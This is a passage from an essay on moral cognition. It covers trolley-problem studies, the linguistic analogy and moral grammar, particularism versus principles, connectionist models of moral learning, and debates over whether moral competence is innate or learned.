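Few people judged Ned and Oscar differently, which made it harder to test whether they could explain the difference. Only 5.8% of people who judged both cases in one session gave different verdicts. Hauser and colleagues therefore wrote to people who had judged one case in line with the principle of double effect, and asked them about the other an average of 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 33% condemned Ned and permitted Oscar. This figure probably overstates how common the pattern is, since everyone in the group had already given one of the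 two predicted answers. The researchers could clearly classify only 23 of the justifications, and just three of those were sufficient.

These results support the distinction between operative and express principles, and count against the view that people reach such judgements by consciously applying a principle they could state. But they don't show which unconscious principle people use. Hauser, Young and Cushman, in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, compare moral judgement to catching a fly ball, where a fielder runs to the right spot without being able to state the equation for the ball's path. The fielder may not be solving that equation even unconsciously, because it is often enough to run so that the ball stays at a suitable angle in view. A person who can't explain a moral judgement may likewise be using something simpler than the principle of double effect.

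### Action, intention and contact

*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) separated three differences that earlier cases had often combined. Its 332 participants rated harmful acts and omissions on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The cases formed 18 pairs, six for each difference.

In one set of cases, a runaway boxcar is heading toward five people. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge, so that the boxcar hits him and slows down before it reaches the five. Jeff lets the man drop when he could have prevented it. Frank pushes the man off by hand. Dennis pulls a lever that turns the boxcar onto a side track, but the lever also drops a man in front of it. Comparing Evan with each of the others isolates one difference at a time.

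| People judge harm worse when | Comparison with Evan | Difference in mean rating | Sufficient justifications across all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| the agent causes it by acting, not by failing to act | Jeff | 0.70 | 81% |
| it is a means, not a side effect | Dennis | 0.50 | 32% |
| the agent touches the victim | Frank | 1.07 | 60% |

People's ratings differed in the expected direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. The distinction between means and side effects usually had a small effect, half a point or less in five of its six pairs. It was also the distinction people found hardest to explain. Most could state that acting is worse than failing to act, so people can be aware of some principles that match their judgements. Many could also identify physical contact as the difference, but were reluctant to accept that it mattered morally.

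Mikhail's rules can account for part of this pattern. In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail (2013) revised his definition of harmful battery to require a voluntary act, an intention to cause harmful or offensive contact, and harmful contact. Letting a man drop is not a voluntary act in this sense, so Jeff does not commit battery. The contact can be between the victim and a boxcar, though, so Evan commits battery just as Frank does. The act tree for Footbridge includes two further batteries, touching the man and throwing him, which might explain why people judge pushing more harshly. But Mikhail would then need a rule for adding batteries together, because one intended battery is already enough to forbid the act.

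Marc Hauser, a co-author of both web studies, resigned from Harvard in 2011 after the university found him responsible for scientific misconduct. In 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that he had fabricated and falsified research results. The findings concerned his experiments on monkeys, not the studies of human moral judgement. Other researchers have since found the same difference between switch and footbridge cases.

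### Force, culture and kinship

In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Joshua Greene and colleagues examined what makes pushing seem so bad. Greene reports in *Moral Tribes* (2013) that about 31% of people approved of pushing the man off the footbridge by hand and 33% of using a pole, but 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by throwing a switch. All three agents use the man's body to stop the trolley, so Mikhail's model forbids all three acts. The pole result suggests that people object to the force of the agent's own muscles rather than to touch. Greene attributes this aversion to an automatic emotional response. He also described an agent who knocks a man off a footbridge while running to reach a switch. About 81% approved, although this agent also used muscular force. Intention therefore still matters, but its effect seems to depend on how the agent causes the harm, which the four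 conditions of double effect would not lead one to expect.

The web study gives little information about other cultures. Its visitors came from 120 countries, but all answered in English, and 2,218 of the 2,646 people who judged Denise or Frank were from the United States. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) later analysed judgements by 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, people found it most acceptable to divert the trolley onto a side track and least acceptable to push the man, with the looping track in between. The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied substantially between countries. The shared order is good evidence for some common way of analysing these cases, but it does not specifically support Mikhail's rules, which treat the looping track and the footbridge alike. Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) repeated Greene's comparisons in 45 countries and found that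 personal force mattered in every cultural group they examined.

Cultural variation may be a more serious problem for the stage of the model in which people work out intentions. In *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) argue that people seek information about a wrongdoer's intentions when the benefits, such as greater accuracy, outweigh the mental effort and social risks, and that they give more weight to signs that a harm was unintentional when the wrongdoer is a relative. On this account, some moral judgements depend fully on what the agent had in mind and others almost ignore it. In Mikhail's model, by contrast, people always sort effects into means, ends and side effects. A defender could reply that people always do this sorting but that communities give its results different weight. The model would then need a way to set the weights.

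Martin (2012) argues in *Against the Linguistic Analogy* that the model also fails to explain why sizeable minorities disagree with the verdicts it predicts, why men and women sometimes judge differently, and why people favour the young, their relatives and members of their own group. In the web study, for example, 61% of women and 49% of men judged Ned's act permissible. This 12-point difference is almost as large as the 14-point difference between women's judgements of Ned and Oscar. Both sexes still judged Ned more harshly than Oscar, so women and men may use the same distinction but differ in how readily they accept sacrifices of this kind.

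Martin concludes that either Mikhail has chosen the wrong rules or a moral grammar is the wrong kind of model. The evidence from trolley cases supports the first possibility more clearly, since a linguist whose rules don't match speakers' judgements would normally revise the rules before giving up on grammar. Mikhail could instead treat the answers that conflict with his rules as performance errors, but then more than half of the people who judged Ned's case would have made a mistake. He would need evidence of this, for example that people who read the case more carefully tend to change their minds.

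The rules also cover only a small part of morality, as Mikhail's own analysis of Greene's dilemmas shows. Greene had divided his dilemmas into "personal" and "impersonal" ones for a brain-imaging study. Mikhail found that 22 of the 25 personal dilemmas involved deliberate battery, murder or both. Only five of the 19 impersonal ones involved battery. The other 14 included fraud, tax evasion, theft and insider trading, and neither the prohibition of battery nor its exceptions could explain why such acts are wrong.

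### Floods, brothers and secrets

The train cases test people on new situations. Hauser and colleagues say they use artificial dilemmas partly because nobody has experience of their details. But most of the novelty comes from combining familiar features, such as bodily harm, consent, the number of lives and the agent's aims.

The model also predicts verdicts for new combinations of these features in cases that don't involve trains. Suppose a flood is about to sweep away five campers, and a lock-keeper can open a gate that sends the water down a side channel where one man is fishing. The act tree is the same as for Bystander, so opening the gate is permissible. If the gate is stuck, suppose she can save the campers only by sending a barge into the gap where the water is coming through. A man is asleep on board, and the impact will kill him. If the barge would block the gap without him, his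 injury is a side effect, and sending it is also permissible. If the barge will hold only because of his weight, his injury is a means, and sending it is forbidden. A person could give the predicted answer to all three versions without having thought about floods before. But the results for Ned suggest that many people would not condemn the lock-keeper for relying on the man's weight.

The model is much less useful when a case includes a feature it has no rule for. If the man fishing in the side channel is the lock-keeper's brother, the act tree still contains one battery, one homicide and five rescues, so the verdict doesn't change. Many people would think the relationship matters. Mikhail could add a kinship rule to match their judgements, but because the rule would be based on those judgements, it could not have predicted them.

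A similar problem arises when a child hears a secret from a friend for the first time. Repeating it would involve no harmful bodily contact, so the prohibition of battery doesn't apply, and there is no prohibition for the principle of double effect to make an exception to. If everything the rules do not forbid is permissible, the model implies that she may repeat the secret to anyone. To reach a better verdict, she needs to recognise that her friend's trust gives her a reason to keep quiet. A perfect score on all twelve train cases would not show that she could do this.

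## Could moral competence be generative without rules?

Mikhail's rules cover bodily harm but not secrets, and morality may be more rule-like in some areas than in others. Adam Smith thought so in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), where he compared the rules of justice to the rules of grammar because both are exact. Someone who owes ten pounds must pay precisely ten pounds, at the agreed time. He compared the rules of the other virtues to critics' advice on writing elegantly, which he called "loose, vague, and indeterminate".

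Smith thought gratitude had perhaps the most precise rules of these other virtues, but he found even those rules full of exceptions. Suppose a friend once lent you money when you were in trouble, and now he is in trouble. Should you lend him money? How much, and for how long? Smith thought that, depending on the two people and their circumstances, you might refuse him a halfpenny without being ungrateful, or lend him ten times what he lent you and still be ungrateful.

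As Schwind (2017) notes in *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy*, this passage shows that the comparison between morality and grammar is older than modern linguistics. But Smith meant the grammar that people learn from books, whereas speakers follow Chomsky's principles without knowing it. People might therefore follow an exact rule of gratitude unconsciously, even if nobody can state it. Still, good writers keep producing new elegant sentences, and no critic has reduced this ability to rules. Smith's contrast suggests that people may judge new cases of gratitude or kindness in the same way.

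### What a kind person knows

In *Virtue and Reason*, John McDowell (1979) defends a view of this kind. A kind person, he argues, can reliably tell what kindness requires, and this takes more than noticing people's feelings. Sometimes an act will upset one person, but the important fact is that another person has a right to it, and a kind person must recognize when this is so. McDowell concludes that kindness, fairness and the other virtues are aspects of a single sensitivity to what situations require, and he counts this sensitivity as knowledge.

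McDowell thinks that no adult's moral outlook can be written down as general principles from which, given the facts of a situation, each correct judgement follows. However carefully a person drew up a code, there would be cases in which applying it mechanically struck her as wrong, even though she had not changed her mind. One of his examples is missing a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. A woman who adopted this as a rule might still go to the party if it was her dying father's birthday, or if the friend rang with the same trouble every Saturday. She could add both exceptions to her code and later meet a case that needed a third.

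McDowell's virtuous person sees which fact about a situation matters most, rather than applying a code. A friend's distress may matter most on one evening and a father's health on another, and she has not ranked the two in advance.

McDowell thinks an unprejudiced reader should find it plausible that every moral code would fail, but he does not prove it. A defender of moral grammar would also expect people to be bad at writing down principles they hold unconsciously. McDowell replies, drawing on Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following, that we have no good reason to suppose there must be such principles.

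### Adding two

In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines someone extending the series 2, 4, 6, 8 who continues correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008. His terms up to 1000 fit the rule "add 2", but they also fit a stranger rule, on which each of the first 500 terms is twice its position in the series and each later term is four times its position minus 1000. The 501st term is then 4 × 501 − 1000 = 1004, and the 502nd is 1008. Even if he tells us early on that he is adding 2 each time, that doesn't settle which rule he is following, because he might say the same after 1000 and insist that we have gone wrong.

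McDowell thinks we are still right to be confident that people will write 1002. We tend to explain this confidence by imagining a formula in the person's mind that mechanically produces the answers, but he thinks this explanation adds nothing, because our evidence for the formula is the same finite run of answers we already had. We actually rely on the fact that people with a common human nature and a shared way of life find the same things similar.

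He then applies this to moral teaching. Adults show a child what to do in a few cases and talk a little about why, and the child goes on to new cases without further help. If she has picked up a hidden formula, we must explain how she guessed it from so little, which seems harder to explain than her simply going on in the right way. McDowell prefers to say that such teaching changes which similarities she notices. Chomsky faced the same problem about grammar but concluded that children are born with part of the knowledge.

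This argument removes one reason to insist that morality must have a code, but it doesn't show that morality lacks one. The argument also applies to the series of even numbers, which has a simple formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) adds that the argument seems to apply wherever people use concepts or reason, so it shows nothing special about morality. The entry says Kantians would have no cause for worry if the argument left Kant's supreme moral principle with the same standing as a basic rule of logic.

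Bergqvist (2009), in *Semantic Particularism and Linguistic Competence*, defends an account of linguistic competence that draws on particularism in ethics. If she is right, moral competence could still be like linguistic competence without a moral grammar, because neither would consist of rules.

### Reasons that change sides

Particularism is the view that good moral judgement does not depend on moral principles. Its best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, wrote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism* that principles are "at best crutches" which a morally sensitive person would not need. He thinks they may even lead people into error.

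Dancy's main argument is that the same feature can count in favour of one act and against another. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), he gives the example of a boy who squashes worms for fun. The pleasure an act would give someone is usually a reason for it, but the boy's pleasure makes his act worse. Similarly, the fact that a remark would be funny may be a good reason to make it, but a reason against making it at somebody's expense. Dancy calls this view holism about reasons. He also distinguishes a reason from other facts that affect it. A receptive audience enables humour to be a reason, and a gloomy mood that needs lifting may strengthen that reason.

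Holism is a problem for any method that gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the weights. But it's easy to write a finite rule for reasons that count for an act in some cases and against it in others. Suppose a remark gains 2 points for being funny and loses 1 for hurting someone. If it's both funny and hurtful, it loses another 3, because the joke makes the victim a laughing stock.

| Remark | Score |
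|---|---|
| Dull and harmless | 0 |
| Funny and harmless | 2 |
| Dull and hurtful | −1 |
| Funny and hurtful | 2 − 1 − 3 = −2 |

Humour improves the harmless remark by 2 points and worsens the hurtful one by 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Pekka Väyrynen, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have made the general form of this objection. Reasons may depend on context in a way that a finite set of principles describes. McKeever and Ridge read Kant as holding such a view, on which a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only if the act is consistent with the moral law. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that did hold would be "cosmic accidents". But whether they would be accidents depends on why reasons behave as they do, and holism alone doesn't settle that.

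A particularist could go further and say that no finite formula takes us from the reasons in a case to the overall verdict. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, argues that particularists are committed to this, and that it undermines their talk of reasons. We normally understand a reason in favour of an act as something that, together with the other reasons, helps to make the act right. If there is no finite account of how reasons combine, it is unclear what "in favour" means.

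### No learning without a pattern

Suppose a coin toss settled the verdict on each possible combination of 20 features. A learner who memorised all the verdicts but one would still have only an even chance of getting the last one right. People who learn from some moral cases and then judge others correctly must therefore be responding to something the cases have in common.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, use this point against particularism. Our verdict on an act changes as we learn more facts about it. We may think it wrong because it broke a promise, then right because it saved a life, then wrong again because many more people died as a result. Anyone who understands "right" and "wrong" can judge acts they have never considered in this way, although they learned the words from a finite number of examples. Jackson, Pettit and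 Smith argue that if right acts had nothing in common that a description could capture, those examples would be no guide to new cases. They conclude that there must be a pattern, and that a statement of it would be a moral principle, however complicated.

They argue against the shapelessness thesis. According to *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2013), this thesis holds that the actions to which a moral word correctly applies have no natural feature in common. It is compatible with the widely accepted view that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. A list of every possible act and its verdict would fit that view even if coin flips had decided the verdicts, and both sides agree that such a list would not be a moral principle. So the argument depends on people's ability to learn.

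McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, offer particularists a reply. Tin openers come in many shapes, and a physicist who ignored their use would see no sense in grouping them together. Moral reasons may likewise form a group that makes sense only from a moral point of view. This is a good answer to someone who expects to find the pattern in physics, but anyone can say what tin openers have in common, which is that people use them to open tins. The analogy therefore supports a pattern in terms of purposes, and so perhaps a principle in those terms. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, argues that general factors not specific to evaluation can explain why value words seem shapeless. If so, shapelessness would not set moral competence apart from competence with other concepts.

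Dancy's own description of moral competence is harder to assess. In *Moral Reasons*, he credits the virtuous person with a "contentless ability" to discern what matters when it matters. Nate Jackson (2016) warns that particularism is in serious trouble if it can't explain how moral education is possible, and an ability without content seems to leave little to teach. But Dancy allows that knowledge of particular cases can equip people for later ones, and that a principle can serve as a "reminder" of the importance a feature can have, as Benedict Smith (2006) explains in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*. Someone who has seen a joke humiliate a guest will look out for that danger at the next dinner. She still has to decide whether it matters this time, though, and that is the ability Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith wanted explained.

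### Principles with room for judgement

Several philosophers accept moral principles but deny that principles alone can settle every case. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross listed what he called prima facie duties: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and non-maleficence (not harming others). Each always counts for or against an act, but its weight depends on the circumstances, and no explicit method gives an overall verdict when duties conflict. If I have promised to meet a friend and pass an injured stranger on the way, fidelity and beneficence both apply, and I have to judge which matters more.

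Ross can therefore write down only part of his basis for judging new cases. Schwind tests Ross's list against Mikhail's findings and thinks they at least partly support Ross. He also points out that Mikhail designed his cases to avoid conflicts between moral rules. These cases may show which features people find relevant, but not how people weigh one duty against another.

Dancy's example of the funny remark doesn't refute Ross, since humour isn't on Ross's list. Ross could say that the harmless joke is good because it benefits people and the cruel one is bad because it harms somebody. A particularist then has to argue that even a benefit can count against an act, as the worm-squasher's pleasure seems to, and that a harm can count in favour of one.

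Mark Lance and Margaret Little replace exceptionless principles with defeasible generalisations, which hold under normal or privileged conditions. On their view, lying is wrong, but in a game where all the players enjoy deceiving each other, conditions are not normal and the objection to lying no longer applies. Richard Holton suggests instead that principles contain a hidden clause, "that's it". If an act is a lie and that's it, meaning that no other principle supersedes this one given the facts, then the act is wrong. People can learn a short list of such generalisations, but they have to judge for themselves whether conditions are normal or whether another principle supersedes the one they are applying.

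McKeever and Ridge argue that even this judgement requires principles. They accept, at least for the sake of argument, that reasons depend on context, but hold that moral skill is possible only if this dependence is regular, with finite numbers of considerations that can be reasons and of conditions that can enable or defeat them. Knowing the verdict on one case presupposes only default principles, which hold other things being equal. But a person of practical wisdom can judge reliably across the full range of new circumstances, and they think this requires at least an implicit grasp of a complete set of exceptionless principles.

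Their conclusion is only as strong as that description of the wise person. Mark Schroeder objects that nobody may be that wise, and that a more modest wisdom doesn't require exceptionless principles. Uri Leibowitz thinks of moral wisdom as a wide-ranging skill that can fail in completely new circumstances. This is a believable picture of actual people, but it means that their moral skill is generative only within limits.

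### A network that learns to judge

Neural networks show how a finite system can judge new cases correctly without being given a rule. A network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, its weight. A unit multiplies each signal it receives by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and sends on a signal that depends on the total. The weights start out random. During training, the network classifies one example after another, and after each mistake the training procedure changes the weights slightly to reduce the error.

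Paul Churchland proposed in *The Neural Representation of the Social World* (1996) that people acquire moral knowledge in much this way. Each case produces a pattern of activity in the network, which can be pictured as a point in a space with very many dimensions. Training groups similar cases into regions around prototypes, or typical examples, of things like cruelty or a broken promise. The network then classifies a new case by where it falls in this space. Churchland's account offers a possible mechanism for what McDowell calls noticing similarities. McDowell has no reason to object to a mechanism, since he allows that facts about someone's physiology can be good grounds for predicting what they will do.

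A tiny network could reproduce the table of remarks. One input is 1 if the remark is funny and 0 otherwise, and another is 1 if the remark is hurtful and 0 otherwise. Their connections to the output have weights of 2 and −1. A further unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output has a weight of −3. The output is 0, 2, −1 or −2, as in the table, so a network can easily handle reasons that count in favour of a remark in one case and against it in another.

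One can read a rule off a network this small. A network with millions of weights also has a finite formula, which is the full list of weights and the way the units combine them, but nobody could teach it to a child or offer it as a reason for a verdict. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could fairly call this formula a pattern, but it isn't much of a moral principle, because it neither guides anyone nor explains why an act is wrong. The two sides can agree that a finite system responds to a pattern and still disagree about whether a shorter and more illuminating statement of that pattern exists.

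In *Connectionism, Moral Cognition, and Collaborative Problem Solving* (1996), Andy Clark agreed with Churchland that moral know-how may be too rich to condense into a few rules, but thought Churchland had underrated what people do with rules when they talk to each other. On Clark's view, a maxim such as "don't make fun of people who can't answer back" directs another person's attention to part of a case they had overlooked, and helps people who disagree to work on a problem together.

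New features show the limits of what a network has learned. Suppose the tiny network had a third input, connected directly to the output, that was 1 if the remark gave away a secret and 0 otherwise. If no training example involved a secret, this input would always be 0 during training. Standard training changes a connection's weight in proportion to the signal it carries, so this weight would stay at its random starting value. If that value were 0.4, a funny and harmless remark that gave away a secret would score 2.4, slightly better than the 2 it would score if it didn't. A network with no input for secrets would score both remarks 2.

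A larger network might do better if its inputs described secrets in terms it had already learned to use, such as trust, expectation and disappointment. A betrayed secret could then fall close to the broken promises. This would depend on the training examples and how the network represented them. Researchers can test it directly on language models, which are very large networks of this kind.

### The first secret

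A defender of principles can say that a child who hears a secret from a friend for the first time already has a principle that covers the case. Ross might treat it as a matter of fidelity, because by agreeing to listen she has more or less promised to keep quiet. But to use the principle, she must first see that agreeing to hear a secret is like making a promise, and she can't learn that from "keep your promises."

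Ross has a further difficulty if no duty the child knows covers the secret. As Schwind explains, Ross thinks people come to know the duties by "intuitive induction": they notice that a feature counts the same way in several concrete situations, and so recognise a general truth. This can explain how the child learns from her first secret, but she must see that her friend's trust matters in the first few cases before she knows the duty.

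Particularists can easily allow that she could do this, but they find it harder to explain why her friend's trust strikes her as important when the colour of her friend's shoelaces doesn't. McKeever and Ridge complain that particularism flattens the moral landscape, because it lets almost anything be a reason in some context. Dancy can reply that some features matter by default. Pain, for example, needs a further explanation only when it isn't bad. This helps with pain, which the child knows well, but it doesn't explain how she recognises that an unfamiliar feature matters by default.

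McDowell would say that her upbringing has changed what she finds similar, so that telling the secret seems to her like breaking a promise. This may be true of her and false of the boy next door, who has kept his promises equally well but thinks of a secret as news. If we wait to see which of them tells, and then say that the other had the right sensitivity, we have explained nothing. We would need evidence from before they had a secret to keep, such as their answers when asked which familiar cases seem alike to them, and why.

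## Is moral competence inborn or learned, and how far does learning reach?

The girl who keeps her first secret and the boy who passes his on may have grown up differently, or they may have differed from birth. Whether her competence is inborn is a separate question from whether it is generative. A learned competence can be generative, since a pupil who has learned to add in columns can add any two whole numbers, including pairs that nobody has added before. But an inborn response may be of little use in new cases. Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, gives the example of people's fixed reaction of fear when an object looms towards them. Starlings, by contrast, have an inborn mechanism for learning songs that lets them imitate many other birds, so their ability is both inborn and open-ended.

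The two questions became entangled because Chomsky's main argument for inborn grammar starts from how much children can do with little evidence. If a similar argument works for morality, people are born with part of a moral grammar, and it helps explain how they judge new cases. If the argument fails, they may still judge new cases just as well using something they have learned.

### A mistake children don't make

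An English-speaking child hears pairs such as "The dog is barking" and "Is the dog barking?" These pairs fit a rule that moves the first "is" to the front, but they also fit a rule that moves the "is" of the main clause, which requires knowing how the words group together. For "The dog that is hungry is barking", the first rule gives "Is the dog that hungry is barking?" and the second gives the correct "Is the dog that is hungry barking?" In *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation* (1987), Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted 30 children aged three to five to ask questions of this kind. The children made other mistakes, but never the kind of error the first rule predicts.

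This is the standard illustration of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus:

1. Many different rules fit the sentences a child hears.
2. The correct rule is often not the simplest.
3. Children rarely or never hear the sentences that would rule out the alternatives, and adults don't explain the rule to them.
4. Children reliably arrive at the correct rule anyway.
5. They must therefore have some inborn knowledge of language that narrows the choice.

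Every learner needs some unlearned starting point, as the philosopher Peter Railton (2016) points out in *Moral Learning*. Chomsky makes the stronger claim that children start with knowledge specific to language, because a general ability to find patterns would not be enough.

Linguists still dispute the premises. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued in 2002 that questions like the one about the hungry dog are not as rare as Chomsky had supposed. Dąbrowska (2015), in *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?*, also disputes the fourth step, citing studies in which adult native speakers differed considerably in their knowledge of their language's grammar. If speakers don't all arrive at the same grammar, an inborn grammar has less to explain.

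### The moral version

Chomsky extended the argument to ethics in *Language and Problems of Knowledge* (1988). He wrote that a child acquires a moral system that applies widely and often precisely, and that the environment is "far too impoverished and indeterminate" to supply it. He thought experience could explain why individuals and cultures differ, but that their moral systems must have a common basis in human nature. He presented this as speculation on a little-understood subject.

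Susan Dwyer gave the argument a more definite form in 1999, starting from the distinction between moral and conventional rules. A child who draws this distinction thinks that hitting is more serious than wearing pyjamas to school, that it is wrong because it hurts someone, and that it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Children begin to draw it between the ages of two and three. Yet parents don't explain the distinction, they punish breaches of both kinds of rule, and they differ greatly from one another in how they raise their children. Dwyer concluded that moral abilities "emerge over time in an environment that is impoverished" compared with what the abilities eventually cover.

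In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail adds evidence that young children reason somewhat like lawyers. At three or four, they use a person's purpose to distinguish two acts with the same result. About a year later, they adjust punishments to whether someone committed an offence or only helped. By five or six, they excuse someone who was mistaken about the facts, but not someone mistaken about right and wrong. Mikhail can also point out that adults who can't explain why they judge the switch and footbridge cases differently could hardly have taught their children the principle behind those judgments.

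The hypothesis is still current in this strong form. *Early ethics* (2026), a study of preschool children and their mothers, describes universal moral grammar as a set of innate principles that precede culture and language. These principles include the three distinctions that Cushman, Young and Hauser tested in adults.

The moral argument is nevertheless weaker than Chomsky's argument about language. The blog Mixing Memory (2004) observed that Chomsky's version implies that no amount of input could account for what children know, and doubted that ethicists want to make the same claim about morality. An adult who has noticed that purposes matter can tell a child, "He didn't mean to," whereas few parents could explain to a three-year-old which "is" to move to form a question.

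### What parents teach

Prinz thinks children get plenty of evidence for the distinction between moral and conventional rules. Parents tend to assert their power and appeal to rights when a child commits a moral offence, but to reason and appeal to social order when a child breaks a convention. Researchers have observed this with three-year-olds, and have found different styles of discipline for the two kinds of rule in Japan and India too. Children also get evidence from their peers, who laugh at a classmate in pyjamas but get angry with one who starts fights. A child who copied these reactions would learn the distinction, even if nobody stated it.

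A defender of Dwyer could reply that this covers only what children do, and that no child learns from experience that it is wrong to be an axe murderer or an embezzler. Prinz answers that adults also tell children not to harm others, and that this rule extends to new cases. He predicts that children will be bad at guessing what adults think when familiar examples are a poor guide, as with rules about sex or rank. He challenges nativists, who hold that moral knowledge is partly inborn, to name a conclusion that children draw without enough instruction.

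The rule "Don't harm others" easily covers the axe murderer, but it covers the embezzler only if the child can see that altering figures in a ledger harms someone. It doesn't distinguish the man at the switch from the man on the footbridge, since both harm someone. Prinz's reply therefore works better against Dwyer's example than against Mikhail's.

In *Nativism and Moral Psychology* (2008), Chandra Sripada points out that parents state many moral norms outright, such as "Don't take what isn't yours," whereas nothing they say resembles the principles of grammar. He thinks inborn biases make some norms more attractive, and so more likely to spread, but don't supply the norms themselves. In *Moral Nativism: A Sceptical Response* (2010), Kim Sterelny agrees that moral thinking develops reliably and is probably an adaptation. But he argues that adults organise the environment in which children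 learn it, so the stimulus isn't poor.

Dupoux and Jacob criticised the analogy on wider grounds in *Universal moral grammar: a critical appraisal* (2007). Chomsky explained the differences between languages by inborn switches, called parameters. For example, one setting puts prepositions before nouns and another puts them after. Some defenders of moral grammar hoped to explain moral diversity in the same way. Dupoux and Jacob doubted that cultures differ by the settings of a few switches, and found grammatical concepts of little use in explaining moral development. *Le langage et son acquisition* (2008), a report on the seminar from which their article grew, accepts that moral intuitions are partly automatic and biologically determined, but adds that they interact deeply with a person's beliefs, which depend on the person's place in society.

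Dwyer and Hauser replied in 2008 that Dupoux and Jacob were rejecting far too much. Their later article with Bryce Huebner, *The Linguistic Analogy* (2010), still lists the poverty of the stimulus among the reasons for adopting the analogy. It also says that the analogy requires an account of how moral competence develops and which parts of it are uniquely moral. This is a reasonable defence of a research programme, but until researchers have such an account, they can't be confident that general learning is insufficient to produce moral competence.

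Rex and Abrantes (2016) take a middle position in *Moral Nativism*. They find little evidence for moral principles with parameters, but think children learn moral rules so easily that the brain must be prepared for it in some way. Sripada's biases would be enough to prepare it.

### Helpers and hinderers

The nativist case would be stronger if babies evaluated behaviour before anyone could have taught them to. In *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up from below, and another pushed it back down. The researchers then offered each baby both characters to see which one it would reach for. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. If the babies had chosen at random, the chance of all 12 six-month-olds picking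 the helper would have been 1 in 4,096.

Other babies chose between one of these characters and a neutral one. Seven out of eight in each age group preferred the helper to the neutral character, and seven out of eight preferred the neutral character to the hinderer. Later studies found more complicated preferences. Railton cites a finding that eight-month-olds prefer a puppet that hinders a hinderer to one that helps the hinderer.

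*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports that a replication called ManyBabies 4 did not reproduce the earlier finding that infants prefer helpers. Researchers in 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and analyzed data from 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Of those who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed an object that wasn't alive, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50% expected by chance. The researchers concluded that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or doesn't exist.

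The replication used videos, while the babies in 2007 saw a live puppet show. This may have affected the result, but it's not an easy defense of the original finding, because Hamlin was on the replication team and, as the ManyBabies4 website notes, had published her own video version in 2015. The new study tested only the hill scene, so it doesn't directly refute the findings about punishing hinderers or about fair shares. But those findings come from the same kind of small study, so they can't support much until large groups of laboratories have replicated them.

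Even a solid preference for helpers would not have shown that babies have a moral grammar. Jacob and Dupoux (2008), in *Developmental Psychology*, asked whether the original finding revealed a precursor of moral judgement. A baby can like one puppet better than another without thinking that the other did something forbidden. A six-month-old has also had time to learn that helpful people are good to be near. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* (2025) takes a nativist view of fairness that is consistent with moral grammar, but acknowledges that it will take more theoretical work and ingenious experiments to show how a theory about permitted and forbidden harm could explain infants' sense of fairness.

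### Learning how far a rule extends

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Shaun Nichols and colleagues explain in detail how a child could learn a subtle moral distinction from a few examples. They ask why people think many rules forbid doing something but not allowing it to happen. Mikhail's model builds this distinction into its definition of battery, whereas Nichols and colleagues think children can infer it from the examples they get.

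Suppose a girl is working out a household rule about mess, which could be narrow or broad. The narrow rule forbids four kinds of act: spilling drinks, dropping crumbs, scattering toys and emptying drawers. The broad rule also forbids leaving any of these messes when somebody else made it, so it covers eight kinds of violation. Her parents give her three examples of breaking the rule. All three are things somebody did, such as spilling milk, so both rules fit them.

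But if the broad rule were correct, it would be a coincidence that all three examples also fit the narrow one. If each example is chosen at random from the kinds of act the rule forbids, it has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one. The three together have probabilities of (1/4)³ = 1/64 and (1/8)³ = 1/512, so they are eight times as likely under the narrow rule. If the girl initially thought the two rules equally likely, the probability of the narrow rule is now 8/(8 + 1), or about 0.89.

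| Examples, all of things somebody did | Odds in favour of the narrow rule | Probability of the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 0.97 |

The girl can now judge cases she has no examples of. She can be sure that emptying drawers is forbidden, even if nobody has mentioned it, because both rules forbid it. She gives a probability of only 0.11 to having to clear up her brother's crumbs. One example of a child in trouble for leaving crumbs would change her mind completely, because the narrow rule can't explain that example.

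Nichols and colleagues studied records of parents talking to young children and found that nearly all the violations the parents mentioned were things someone had done. They also taught adults made-up rules by example. People who saw only examples of someone doing something usually took the rule to forbid only doing it, while those who also saw examples of someone allowing it took the rule to forbid both. This is good evidence that people can learn from examples in this way, although adults already know many rules that forbid only actions and may expect a new one to be similar.

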